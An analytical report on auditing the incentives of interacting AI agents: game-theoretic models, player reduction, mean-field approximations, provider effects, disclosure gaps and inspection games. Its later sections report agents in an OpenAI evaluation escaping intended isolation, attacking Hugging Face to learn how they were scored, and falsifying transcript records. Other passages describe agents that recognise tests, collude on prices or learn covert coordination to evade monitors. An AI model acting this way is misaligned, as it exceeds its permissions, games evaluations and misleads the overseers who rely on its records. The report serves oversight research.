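This allows for mistakes but still assumes that agents want higher payoffs. No combination of depth and γ can make a player price high more than half the time in the two-price game. A model that cooperates 70% of the time would therefore look like one that chooses at random. GPT-o1 had an estimated depth of 4.7 in the basic competitive game but only 0.14 in the basic game of mixed motives. It may have reasoned less deeply in the second game, or it may have been willing to cooperate.

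In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Cuhel, Za and Panos measured how well past choices predict new ones, using more than 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models. From a model's behaviour in only 5 to 10 scenarios, their method forecast its behaviour in others with an average R² of 0.51 and a maximum of 0.70. This is useful for a method that needs so little data, but on average it leaves about half of the variation unexplained.

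Some of their findings also show why a general theory of rational play is a poor substitute for testing. Model families reacted in opposite ways to the same instruction to be "rational". When the other player's choices were correlated with their own, models cooperated as much with a stranger as with a copy of themselves. Nash equilibrium assumes that changing your own strategy leaves the other agent's unchanged. An agent that expects its partner to make the same choice may reject that assumption. In the two-price game, it would then compare a payoff of 3 if both choose the high price with 2 if both choose the low price.

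Measured behaviour is probably a better forecast than equilibrium for a market that will keep using the same models and similar prompts. An auditor can also use measured behaviour to find agents that harm others without an incentive to do so, or that cooperate when selfishness would benefit them more. But the forecast needs new data when a developer changes the model, its instructions or what it sees of other agents' work. Affonso's comparisons between versions and Vaid's experiments show how much behaviour can change as a result.

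A behavioural model also can't show which habits will survive if owners keep the agents that earn the most. Huynh and colleagues simulated this selection by using the payoffs they had measured and letting agents copy higher earners. In a population of six, all in one group, the AI model that contributed least spread, because an agent that gives less than its partners earns more than they do whether or not the group succeeds. As it spread, the group succeeded less often. In a population of 30 that mixed at random, the AI model that gave exactly its fair share did best at moderate and high risk, because groups with low contributors failed more often and the low contributors lost their savings too.

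Training can create a similar pressure. If developers reward agents more strongly for what they earn, the agents may start to respond to incentives that today's models ignore. At zero risk, tests of current models would lead an auditor to expect generous contributions, but an agent trained to maximise its own earnings would do best by contributing nothing.

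## Whether a smaller model can stand in for the real system

All of these methods analyse a smaller game than the one the agents play. An influence diagram leaves out minor influences, an empirical game may cover only a dozen strategies, and a regulator who tests a seller's log treats a long-running market as a series of separate rounds. Auditors may also have to model fewer agents than the real system has, because every test run of an AI agent costs money. Whether a result holds for the real system depends on what the smaller model leaves out.

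### Interchangeable agents

Suppose ten AI agents trade in a marketplace, and each can follow any of six policies. There are 6¹⁰ ways to assign policies to agents, about 60 million. If the agents are interchangeable, an analyst needs to know only how many agents follow each policy. With n agents and k policies, the number of distinct profiles is then

(n + k − 1)! / (n! × (k − 1)!)

which is 3,003 here. Suppose each run costs $2 and the analyst wants 100 runs of every profile. Filling the payoff table would cost about $12 billion if the analyst had to tell the agents apart, but about $600,000 if they are interchangeable.

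Agents are interchangeable only if they have the same policies available and earn the same in the same situation, so ten sellers with different costs are not interchangeable. Neither are buyers and sellers, but an analyst can still count how many agents within each group use each policy. If five buyers and five sellers each choose from six policies, there are 252 combinations for each group and 63,504 profiles in total, which would cost about $12.7 million.

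### Player reduction

*Player reduction* lowers the cost further by using a few players to represent many agents. In Wellman et al.'s *hierarchical reduction* (*Approximate Strategic Reasoning Through Hierarchical Reduction of Large Symmetric Games*), each player picks one policy for a whole group of agents. With four players representing the ten agents, the table has 126 profiles and costs about $25,000.

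Treating a group of agents as one player can give the wrong answer, because the agents in a group then switch policy together, while an equilibrium depends on what one agent could gain by switching alone. Suppose each of ten sellers can hold back stock to push up prices. Holding back costs a seller 1 and raises every seller's profit by 0.6, including its own, so a seller that does it alone loses 0.4. If the model instead has five players who each control two sellers, a player that holds back stock gains 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2 for each of its sellers. The reduced game therefore has an equilibrium in which everyone holds back stock, but in the real market any seller could gain 0.4 by no longer doing so.

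*Scaling Simulation-Based Game Analysis through Deviation-Preserving Reduction* (Wiedenbeck and Wellman, 2012) avoids this error by having each player choose for only one agent. When four players represent ten agents, each player treats each of the other three as a group of three agents. The analyst has to simulate each of the player's six policies against 56 combinations of opponents' policies, or 336 profiles in total.

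| Method for ten agents and six policies | Profiles | Cost at $200 each |
|---|---|---|
| All interchangeable agents | 3,003 | $600,600 |
| Hierarchical reduction to four players | 126 | $25,200 |
| Deviation-preserving reduction to four players | 336 | $67,200 |
| Deviation-preserving reduction to three players | 126 | $25,200 |

Wiedenbeck and Wellman prove that if all agents use the same policy, without randomising, this is an equilibrium of their reduced game exactly when it is an equilibrium of the full game. The proof does not extend to agents that randomise. If nine opponents each choose between two policies by tossing a coin, the chance that they all choose the first is 1 in 512. If three players stand in for the nine, the chance is 1 in 8, so the reduced game makes extreme outcomes far too likely.

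To measure the resulting error, they compared reduced games with full games of 12 agents and six strategies, which were small enough to solve. Both reduction methods used 126 profiles. In congestion games, the set of strategies used in equilibrium differed from the correct set by an average of 0.17 strategies with deviation-preserving reduction and 1.05 with hierarchical reduction. In games where agents decide how much credit to extend to one another, the differences were 1.64 and 3.72, so even the better method was often wrong about which strategies agents would use.

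Wellman and colleagues warn that player reduction can be arbitrarily inaccurate in the worst case. An auditor can guard against this by testing the result at full size. If the reduced game suggests that all ten agents will use the same policy, the auditor needs to run only that profile and the five in which one agent switches, at a cost of $1,200. If the agents randomise, the auditor can repeatedly draw the other nine agents' policies at random and test each of the six policies against those draws. According to Wellman and colleagues, Brinkman did a statistical check of this kind in 2018 on simulated financial markets with up to 216 agents, reduced to four or six players. The error from the reduction was small compared with the markets' natural variability.

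Other methods keep all the agents. *Learning Deviation Payoffs in Simulation-Based Games* (Sokota, Ho and Wiedenbeck, 2019) trained neural networks to predict what an agent would earn by deviating, using data on a tiny fraction of the possible outcomes. *Data Structures for Deviation Payoffs* (2023) speeds up calculations for large games with interchangeable agents, but the analyst still has to obtain the payoffs.

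### Mean-field approximation

When there are thousands of agents, an analyst can replace an agent's opponents with the distribution of behaviour across the whole population. In a *mean-field game*, each agent responds to this distribution but is too small to affect it. The analyst starts with a guess at the distribution, finds an agent's best response, and works out what the distribution would be if everyone responded that way. An equilibrium is a distribution that these steps leave unchanged. Repeating the steps does not always lead to an equilibrium, but *An Overview of Some Extensions of Mean Field Games* (Laurière, 2025) notes that averaging over the repetitions is a common remedy.

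For example, suppose n customers each send a job to one of two servers. Server A's delay equals the share of jobs it receives, while server B's delay is always 1/2. In the mean-field equilibrium, every customer uses A half the time. In the real system, a customer that uses A adds to the load there, so its expected delay at A is 1/2 + 1/(2n). It could therefore reduce its average delay by 1/(4n) by always using B. This reduction is 0.025 with ten customers and 0.00025 with a thousand.

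*On Approximate Nash Equilibria in Mean Field Games* (Djete and Touzi, 2026) reviews results for a much wider range of games. A standard result is that the deviation gain shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many agents. Most of these results limit the gain only on average, so an agent could still gain a lot in rare cases. Djete and Touzi prove limits that hold for all agents whatever their starting situation, but these limits require stricter assumptions about how smoothly outcomes depend on the population.

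The approximation can also get worse as the number of rounds grows. Random variation always pushes a finite population slightly away from the predicted distribution. If each round can multiply the difference by L, the errors over H rounds add up to 1 + L + … + L^(H−1), which grows exponentially when L is above 1. *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?* (Yardim, Goldman and He, 2024) proves an upper limit on the deviation gain that contains this sum. It also proves that in some games the deviation gain grows in proportion to the number of rounds unless there are at least on the order of 2^H agents, which is about a million for 20 rounds. Solving the mean-field game can itself be PPAD-complete, so the approximation does not always make the problem easier.

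The guarantee in *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (2026) covers only policies that depend on the time and on the agent's own situation, which excludes an agent that responds to a particular rival's last price. An auditor who used such a model to look for collusion could therefore miss high prices that sellers sustain by punishing whoever undercuts them.

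#### One unusual agent

The standard theory assumes that agents are alike and that no single agent has much influence. Suppose one customer sends 40% of all jobs in a single batch, while thousands of small customers send the rest. If everyone still uses each server half the time, the small customers put a load of 0.3 on server A. The large customer then has a delay of 0.7 at A and 0.5 at B, so it could cut its average delay by 0.1 by always using B. Adding more small customers does not reduce this gain.

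An analyst can account for a large agent by modelling it separately and letting the small agents respond to both it and the population. *A Probabilistic Approach to Mean Field Games with Major and Minor Players* (2014) develops a way to find approximate equilibria for such cases. The analyst has to know which agents are large before building the model.

Agents can also differ when none of them is large. Cont and Hu (2025), in *Homogenization and Mean-Field Approximation for Multi-Player Games*, sort agents into groups and treat the members of each group as identical. In their example, firms with different production and storage costs sell the same product, and the analyst gives every firm its group's average costs. Cont and Hu prove an upper limit on the resulting error. The best grouping balances two sources of error. Larger groups reduce the error from treating a finite population as infinite,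 but they usually increase the error from averaging because their firms are less similar.

The limit applies to the average deviation gain across all agents, so, like exploitability, it can be low even when one agent has a strong incentive to deviate. A single unusual agent can also make the limit too high to be useful, even if thousands of others are well matched, because the part of the formula that measures differences in how agents' situations change over time uses the largest difference for any agent.

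### Errors in the payoffs

A model can include the right agents and policies but have the wrong payoffs, for example because the simulator misjudges demand. The bound for sampling error in an empirical game also covers these errors. If every payoff is wrong by at most d, an agent in an equilibrium of the model can gain at most 2d by deviating in the real system, or 2d + ε if the equilibrium is approximate and the agent could gain up to ε by deviating in the model. This also holds when agents randomise, because an average of payoffs that are each wrong by at most d is wrong by at most d. *A Direct Reduction from k-Player to 2-Player Approximate Nash Equilibrium* (2010) proves the same bound for a stricter kind of approximate equilibrium, in which every action an agent might play must be nearly optimal.

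The two-price game shows that the error can be as large as 2d. At high/high, each seller earns 3 and could earn 4 by undercutting. If a model overstates the first payoff by 0.5 and understates the second by 0.5, both become 3.5, and high/high looks like an equilibrium even though either seller could gain 1 by undercutting. If the model had overstated both payoffs by 0.5, the deviation gain would have been correct. An auditor should therefore pay most attention to errors that affect some policies more than others.

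A model whose payoffs are off by up to d can also miss real equilibria, because a deviation from a true equilibrium may appear to gain as much as 2d in the model. An auditor who wants to rule out collusion should therefore examine every profile where no deviation gains more than 2d in the model.

None of this limits the harm from omitted strategies, such as the late price cuts in the ten-round pricing game. The 2d argument compares a deviation's payoff in the model with its true payoff, but an omitted strategy has no payoff in the model. Even if d is zero, an agent could gain a great deal by using one. The only limit on this gain that always holds is the agent's highest possible payoff minus what it earns now, which is usually too large to be useful.

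### Many agents, one provider

A model may also be wrong about who is making the decisions. For example, it may treat ten sellers as ten players when most of them use AI agents from the same provider. *Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) studies a large population whose members play many copies of the same game at once and follow instructions from competing providers. Each provider tries to maximise the total payoff of its own clients. It knows every provider's share of the clients in each role, but not which clients will meet.

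Shaki and colleagues prove that if the game is played once and each provider serves only one role, such as buyers or sellers, shared advice does not change which mixes of behaviour are possible across the population. Those mixes are exactly the Nash equilibria of the original game, so an auditor can treat each client as a separate player.

This changes when a provider serves both sides. In a Prisoner's Dilemma example from Shaki and colleagues, both players get −2 if they cooperate and −4 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets −5. One provider has 90% of the clients in each role and another has 10%. In the only equilibrium, the large provider tells all its clients to cooperate, because they mostly meet one another, while the small provider tells all its clients to defect. The large provider's clients average −2.3 and the small provider's average −0.4.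 Shaki and colleagues prove that in any Prisoner's Dilemma of this form, a provider with a large enough share no longer does best by telling everyone to defect, and its clients do worse than its rival's.

In the two-price game, a provider raises its clients' total payoff by telling them to price high only if it serves more than half of the sellers. Pricing high instead of low lowers a seller's payoff by 1 and raises its rival's by 2, whatever the rival does. If the provider serves a share p of the sellers on each side, the rival is also a client with probability p, so telling one client to price high changes the clients' total payoff by 2p − 1 on average. With a share of 90%, the provider's clients earn 2.8 on average, compared with 2 if every seller priced low. The other provider's clients price low and earn 3.8 on average.

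Each high-priced seller could gain 1 by undercutting, but the provider has no reason to let them, because its clients as a whole would lose 0.8 on average for each client that switched to a low price. High prices can therefore persist in a single round, without any agreement between sellers or threat of retaliation. An auditor who tested only one seller at a time might conclude that high prices would not last. The auditor would have to calculate the provider's deviation gain as well as each seller's. Hierarchical reduction is misleading when sellers act independently, but it is more accurate if one provider moves them together.

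This result depends on the strong assumptions that clients follow their instructions and that the provider chooses those instructions to benefit all its clients together. Shaki and colleagues present their work as theory about a possible future, and note that developers typically optimise today's systems to help each user individually. Two sellers using the same model therefore won't necessarily act as one player, especially if their owners give them different goals.

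A larger share does not always hurt a provider's clients. In another of the paper's examples, three players each choose one of two options and those in the majority share a prize. The larger provider's clients do better in this game. When games are repeated, sufficiently patient providers can sustain almost any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than the minimum the others could force on it, even though they cannot see which provider advised a client that deviated.

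### Games written by language models

Language models can save an auditor some work in writing a game down. The survey by Sun and colleagues describes a 2024 system by Mensfelt and colleagues that translates a written description into a formal language, so that a separate program can solve the game. The survey also covers the system that writes out game trees, but it does not report how often either system represents the game correctly, so it offers no evidence that an auditor could rely on a translation without checking it.

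A solver may reject a game with a missing payoff, but it will accept a complete game that describes the wrong situation. Given a description of two sellers who update their prices every morning, a language model could write a game with a single round, a fixed number of rounds, or no known end. In the two-price game, the first two versions lead to low prices, while the third also allows patient sellers to sustain high ones. The 2d limit still applies if the translation gets a payoff slightly wrong, but not if it is wrong about who sees what, when the game ends or which actions are available.

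If the market's rules already exist as code, an auditor can run the code and measure payoffs directly, without translating the rules. Logs are harder to use because they record what agents did but not everything they could have done. Wellman and colleagues cite methods that infer a game from recorded behaviour, generally by assuming that the agents behaved rationally. An auditor could not use a game inferred this way to test whether the same agents respond to their incentives, because the inference assumes that they do.

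### Checking predictions on new data

Whether a person or a language model writes the game, an auditor can test it on data not used to build it. Wellman and colleagues describe using *cross-validation* to choose between models of a game. The analyst fits each model to part of the simulation data and keeps the one that best predicts the rest.

For an incentive audit, the size of a model's errors matters as well as which model is best. Suppose the auditor runs 59 randomly chosen profiles and the model's payoffs are within 0.2 of the measured ones in every case. Ignoring sampling error in the measured payoffs, the auditor can be 95% confident that the model is this accurate on at least 95% of all profiles. But the 2d limit holds only if every relevant payoff is accurate, and the remaining 5% could include the most profitable deviation. The auditor should also run the proposed equilibrium and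 its deviations in the real system where possible.

The new data should come from conditions other than those used to build the smaller model, because agents may behave differently there. Proverbio, Buscemi and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?*, had four language models, now several generations old, play a zero-sum game and a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma in five languages. The models' payoffs varied with the language of the prompt, whether it described an agent as cooperative or selfish, and whether the agents knew how many rounds there would be. A smaller model built from English runs might predict other English runs well but fail on Arabic ones. An auditor could hold out all the runs in one language for testing, or build the smaller model from runs with four, six and eight agents and test it on runs with ten.

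The smaller model's payoffs and its predictions of behaviour need separate tests. To test the payoffs, the auditor can change one agent's policy and compare the resulting gain or loss with the model's prediction. To test the predictions of behaviour, the auditor can change an incentive, such as the profit from undercutting, and see whether the agents respond as predicted. A smaller model of the language models that kept contributing to a shared pool when there was no risk would fail the second test even if its payoffs were exactly right. The auditor could still use it to identify what the setting rewards, but could not use its equilibrium to forecast what those agents will do.

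## What auditors of deployed agents can see, test and enforce

An auditor needs access to the real system to check a smaller model against it, and outsiders usually have very little. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues examined 30 widely used AI agents, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code and Microsoft Copilot Studio. They looked for 45 pieces of information about each agent in what developers had made public by the end of 2025, and gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries. Companies commented substantively on only four of the 30.

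### What developers disclose

Eight of the 45 fields concern safety, such as guardrails, safety evaluations and third-party testing. Across the 30 agents, 135 of the 240 safety entries are empty. The developers of 25 agents have published no internal safety results, and only three agents have documented third-party testing. Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents themselves, and some developers may run tests that they don't publish, so an empty entry does not necessarily mean that a developer neglected safety.

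An incentive audit also needs basic information about the agents, much of which is missing. Twenty-three of the agents are fully closed source. Ten provide detailed traces of their actions with visible reasoning, while twelve offer no usage monitoring or only a notice when the user reaches a limit. Outsiders may not even know that an agent is present. Twenty-one agents have no documented practice of disclosing that they are AI, and six identify themselves to websites much as an ordinary Chrome browser would. Only ChatGPT Agent signs its web requests so that websites can verify their origin.

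Nearly all the agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so an auditor can buy access to the same models, but not to the instructions and tools that each firm has added. Those additions can determine how an agent behaves, as with the GPT-5 mini sellers that colluded under some prompts and competed under others. None of the eight safety fields covers how an agent behaves among other agents, so even a complete entry would not show whether the agent would gain by colluding.

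### The data each method needs

| Method | What the auditor needs | Who holds it | What published studies have used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence diagram or causal game | What each agent sees and can do, and what affects its payoff | The firms that deploy the agents and the operator of the market | Published rules and the analysts' own assumptions |
| Empirical game | Runnable copies of the agents with their real prompts, and a simulator | Each firm has its own agent; the operator has the market's code | Public models with prompts that the researchers wrote |
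| Learned equilibrium | A fast simulator and a payoff for every outcome | The operator has the rules; the firms know their costs and goals | Board games, card games and simple simulated markets |
| Regret test | A log of choices, their probabilities and their results, and a range of plausible costs | The firm that deploys the agent | Logs from simulated sellers |
| Behavioural forecast | Many choices by the same model with the same prompt and history | The developer and the firm that deploys the agent | Public models playing laboratory games |
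| Reading transcripts | A full record of actions and reasoning | The developer or the firm that deploys the agent | Records of about 1,200 OpenAI agents |

None of the game-theoretic studies behind the table's first five rows had full records of competing firms' deployed agents. Transcripts are the only kind of private data in the table that outside investigators have obtained on a large scale, and reading them requires no game theory.

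The first four methods also need counterfactuals, meaning what an agent would have earned by acting differently. An analyst can calculate these from a causal model, measure them by rerunning copies of the agents, or estimate them from random variation in a log. A firm has to introduce that variation while its agent is running. If the agent never tried a lower price and nobody recorded the probabilities of its choices, an auditor can't recover that information later. A regulator that wants to test records therefore has to tell firms what to log before it has reason to suspect them.

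### Agents under one organisation

How much of this data an auditor can get depends on who controls the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes between agents run by one organisation, agents run by several organisations under shared rules, and agents with no common authority. In each setting, an auditor may ask what behaviour is rewarded, whether a particular system would gain by behaving differently, and what the whole group will do.

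All three questions are easiest to answer when one organisation runs every agent. It writes their instructions and sets their permissions, so it can draw a diagram of what each agent sees and is supposed to achieve. It may still not know what the agents are trying to do. Reid and colleagues warn that an agent may interpret an instruction differently from how its author meant it. A firm that buys a model from a developer also doesn't know exactly what the model's training rewarded.

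The organisation can change one agent's policy and rerun the system to find out whether that agent would gain by acting differently. It doesn't need an outsider's permission to do this, but the cost of repeated runs may limit how many alternatives it can try.

Reid and colleagues recommend testing the behaviour of the whole group by putting all the agents in a sandbox and letting them interact for many rounds. They add that current tests use simplified simulations, which may differ widely from real use. Such tests should also catch some failures unrelated to incentives. In AI Village, a public experiment in which AI agents share a chat and a file system, one agent invented a list of 93 contacts. Four agents then spent four days looking for it, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. None of them stood to gain from the search, so an audit of incentives would have missed the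 problem.

The organisation can also enforce its conclusions by stopping an agent, rewriting its instructions or removing its permissions. This control ends when a customer or supplier connects an agent of its own. Reid and colleagues caution that a firm may not notice this, because it built the system to deal with people.

### Several organisations under shared rules

The operator of an online marketplace sees every price and sale and knows how its own ranking algorithm works, while each seller knows its own costs and what it has told its agent. The operator can therefore work out which prices win customers, but it needs the sellers' costs to work out which prices are profitable.

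A seller can estimate what it would have earned at other prices if its rivals had not reacted. To include their reactions, it needs access to their agents, which it usually doesn't have. Reid and colleagues suggest that such a firm build plausible opponents, such as copies of its own agent, but the result depends heavily on the firm's assumptions. They prefer joint tests in a shared sandbox, under an agreement that obliges every participant to take part.

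The operator is in the best position to watch the whole group, and Reid and colleagues propose that it look for synchronised price changes and correlated bids. A synchronised price rise is a good reason to ask for logs, but it does not establish collusion, because sellers also raise their prices together when a common supplier raises its own. Correlated bids do not establish it either, since the bids of apparently honest bidders in blockchain auctions were often strongly correlated. Reid and colleagues are therefore too confident in their worked example, in which this monitoring exposes collusion that the agents' reasoning did not reveal.

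Auditors also need to be able to combine logs from different firms. Reid and colleagues recommend a shared system of identities in which each firm cryptographically signs the record of its own agents' actions. A signature commits the firm to its record and makes later changes detectable, but it does not prove that the record was true.

Shared rules let the operator suspend an agent, delay transactions, pause trading when prices move suspiciously, or require sellers to hand over their logs. Reid and colleagues point out that collusion usually benefits the firms whose agents collude, so the operator has to make monitoring compulsory for everyone.

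### No common authority

On the open internet, an auditor may not know how many players there are. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had more than 1.5 million registered agents, but security researchers could find only about 17,000 human owners. One owner can therefore appear as many independent agents, use them to endorse each other, and distort any reputation score that counts endorsements.

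Nobody can list the players, options and payoffs in this setting, so nobody can say in general what behavior it rewards. A firm can test its own agent against opponents it builds. But an unknown agent may have reasons to hide its abilities, and Reid and colleagues stress that a test can show that an ability is present but not that it is absent. They also report that the infrastructure to monitor the agents as a group does not yet exist.

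They advise firms to assume that any unknown agent may be hostile. In game theory, this amounts to treating the encounter as a two-player zero-sum game and choosing the strategy with the best guaranteed payoff. A firm that does this gives up gains from cooperation. In the two-price game, a seller that prices low is guaranteed 2, while two sellers that trusted each other could each earn 3.

A firm can enforce limits only on its own agent, for example by capping the agent's spending or restricting which services it may contact. Threats of retaliation are also weaker among strangers, because an agent that cheats can return under a new name.

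### METR's investigation at OpenAI

The largest published outside inquiry into a group of agents followed an incident in July 2026. OpenAI had started a cybersecurity evaluation with agents it intended to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI held all the records, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company did not know at the time that this was happening.

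OpenAI then invited two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that they obtained more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. They concluded that the main motive for the attack seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored, not stealing the answers.

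Many of the agents had received tasks that were accidentally impossible. They were looking for a way to pass anyway, and they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained in an unintended way. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never implemented such a check.

The agents stated much of this in their reasoning, which is more direct evidence of motive than an outsider could get from their actions. But a small fraction of the activity was missing from the data, and the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Some of the agents under investigation had also learned to falsify their records, and Wijk and colleagues found small falsified passages in roughly 7% of the transcripts they checked.

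A reader of the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation* objected that the investigators had no access to the model behind most of the activity, and apparently could not rerun the agents with one condition changed. Wijk and colleagues did run some experiments, but the limit is real. Transcripts can show what agents thought they were doing, but an investigator has to rerun the agents to learn what they would have done under another scoring rule.

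#### What a game model might have added

The investigators reconstructed who communicated, what happened and why without calculating an equilibrium. Calculating one from the real scoring rule would have misled an analyst, because the agents had already worked out answers that would have passed and so had nothing to gain from the attack under that rule. Their behaviour makes sense only in a game with the payoffs they believed in and a check they wrongly thought existed. An audit of incentives therefore has to include the agents' beliefs about what is rewarded.

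The investigators could also have used a model to suggest which changes would have prevented the attack. Suppose a pass is worth 1 to an agent, an honest report that the task is impossible is worth r, and joining the group effort gives a chance p of passing. If there is no penalty for cheating, a self-interested agent joins whenever p is greater than r. When honesty earns no credit (r = 0), even a tiny chance of passing is enough. If an honest report earned 0.3, only agents that put their chances above 30% would join. The investigators could have tested this prediction by rerunning the evaluation with different values of r.

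Some agents took risks with their own tasks to gather information for the others. Suppose taking such a risk lowers an agent's own chance of passing by 0.1 and raises the chance of each of 700 agents, including its own, by 0.001. The group gains 0.6 in total, but the agent that takes the risk loses 0.099, so a self-interested agent would refuse. Wijk and colleagues report that some of the agents that took these risks believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway. Those agents had little to lose, so their help is compatible with self-interest. It would be better evidence that the agents were acting as a team if those that still expected to pass helped just as often. An analyst could check this in the existing transcripts.

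### The terms of the investigators' access

OpenAI limited the July inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and excluded earlier incidents in training and the later break-in to its own infrastructure. It could remove any non-public information from the published report. The investigators' private report contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts of reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. The investigators state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

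The investigators took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They acknowledge that they made some drafting decisions partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, though they stand by their conclusions. OpenAI separately hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate its own key findings.

Investigators inside a developer could also help with an incentive audit, since the developer knows what behavior its training rewards and can rerun its models under changed conditions. But they would see only one company's records. When a retailer uses an OpenAI or Anthropic model to set prices, an investigator at the developer has no right to see the retailer's costs or the market's sales records.

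### What existing rules require

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) is the most detailed international statement on these problems. It was written with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries and includes a companion report on managing the risks of AI agents, which lists ten principles.

One principle is multi-agent stability, meaning resistance to failures that come from interactions between agents. Under this principle, developers should set rules for how agents delegate work and share information, and consider how errors could spread. Firms that deploy agents should test how the agents behave together, even if each has passed its own safety tests. Tests are also needed across deployments that share models, tools or infrastructure, and no single firm can run these alone. Casper and Mindermann point out, as the Cooperative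 AI Foundation had before them, that commercial secrecy makes it hard for companies to test their agents against one another.

The main report also recommends research on monitoring groups of agents after deployment, so that overseers can detect coordinated misuse, and on ways to identify agents and trace their actions. Such monitoring and tracing would supply some of the data an incentive audit needs. But a firm could follow all these recommendations and still not know whether its agents would profit from colluding. The report also states that it sets research priorities and is not policy.

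The binding rules Casper and Mindermann cite that come closest to requiring incentive audits are in the EU's AI Act. Providers of high-risk systems must monitor them after release, and systems that keep learning must have safeguards against harmful feedback loops. Neither provision requires anyone to calculate what a group of agents would gain by behaving differently. The regret test for pricing algorithms is still a proposal, so an incentive audit currently depends on a firm's consent, a marketplace's contract or an investigator's general legal powers.

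### Agents and firms that adapt to the test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, which Casper and Mindermann describe as a major practical problem for safety testing. Reid and colleagues suggest telling an agent in some runs that it is being evaluated and in others that it is in real use, while keeping everything else the same. If its prices differ between the two kinds of run, the auditor has found a problem. If they don't, the agent may have ignored both statements and recognised the test from other clues.

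Auditors can avoid much of this difficulty by testing records from real use, because the agent then has no separate test to recognise. But the firm still knows what the auditor will measure, and it might, for example, claim higher costs so that a collusive price looks competitive.

Training can produce a similar adaptation without anyone intending it. If a developer penalises agents whenever a monitor finds them discussing collusion, the agents may learn to coordinate without discussing it. Reid and colleagues therefore advise developers not to use the monitor's scores or the agents' messages to one another in training. They also want marketplaces to keep secret the exact conditions that pause the use of a shared resource, so that agents cannot stay just below the limit.

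### How often to inspect and how much to fine

Game theorists have studied inspection since the arms-control debates of the 1960s. The simplest model compares what a firm gains by breaking a rule with the fine it should expect. Suppose colluding earns a seller an extra g a year. An inspector visits in a given year with probability q, detects collusion with probability d, and imposes a fine F. Collusion does not pay if

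q × d × F ≥ g

If g is $1 million, d is 0.8 and F is $5 million, the probability of an inspection each year must be at least 25%. Doubling the fine halves that probability.

Tests also fail some honest sellers. If an honest seller fails an inspection with probability f, honesty no longer avoids all fines, and the condition becomes

q × (d − f) × F ≥ g

With f at 0.05, the minimum probability of a visit rises to about 27%, and an honest seller pays about $67,000 a year in fines on average. Doubling the fine lets the inspector halve the visits but doesn't change that average, which only a more accurate test can reduce.

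Under the same formula, if agents can recognise an inspection and this lowers d from 0.8 to 0.2, a $5 million fine would not deter collusion even with a visit every year. The fine would have to be at least $6.7 million.

The inspector also has to keep to the plan. Suppose a visit costs $50,000 and has an 80% chance of detecting collusion, catching a colluding seller is worth $500,000 to the inspector, and false alarms are negligible. If the inspector decides each year whether a visit is worthwhile, it won't visit a seller it expects to be honest, and a seller that expects no visit will collude. In equilibrium both randomise, and the seller colludes with probability 50,000/(0.8 × 500,000), or 12.5%. Raising the fine makes the inspector visit less often but doesn't change the rate of collusion, because the fine does not appear in this calculation.

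*Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) explains how an inspector can do better by committing to a probability of inspection. If the inspector announces that it will visit slightly more than 25% of the time, and the seller believes it, the seller does best by never colluding. The visits then cost about $12,500 a year on average and find no violations, so an agency that must justify its budget by the violations it catches may be tempted to stop. A law or contract that fixes the inspection rate would remove that temptation.

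An inspector who watches several sellers should more often visit the ones that could gain the most by colluding. Suppose one large seller could gain $2 million a year by colluding and ten small ones could gain $200,000 each. The fine and the accuracy of inspections are the same for all of them. If it takes a 50% chance of a visit each year to deter the large seller, it takes a 5% chance to deter each small one, which adds up to an average of one visit a year. If the inspector instead chose one of the 11 at random each year, the large seller would have only a 9% chance of a visit, which is too low to deter it.

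*Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) lets the auditor choose both the inspection rates and the size of the penalty, and assumes that heavier penalties also hurt the auditor. The condition for deterrence multiplies the inspection rate by the penalty, so ordinary linear programming cannot find the best plan. The paper gives a polynomial-time algorithm that gets as close to the best plan as desired.

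All these calculations assume that the inspector can identify someone to fine. An AI agent has no money of its own and, as Reid and colleagues note, dismissal and legal liability do not deter it. The inspector has to fine the agent's owner instead, but may not know who that is on the open internet.
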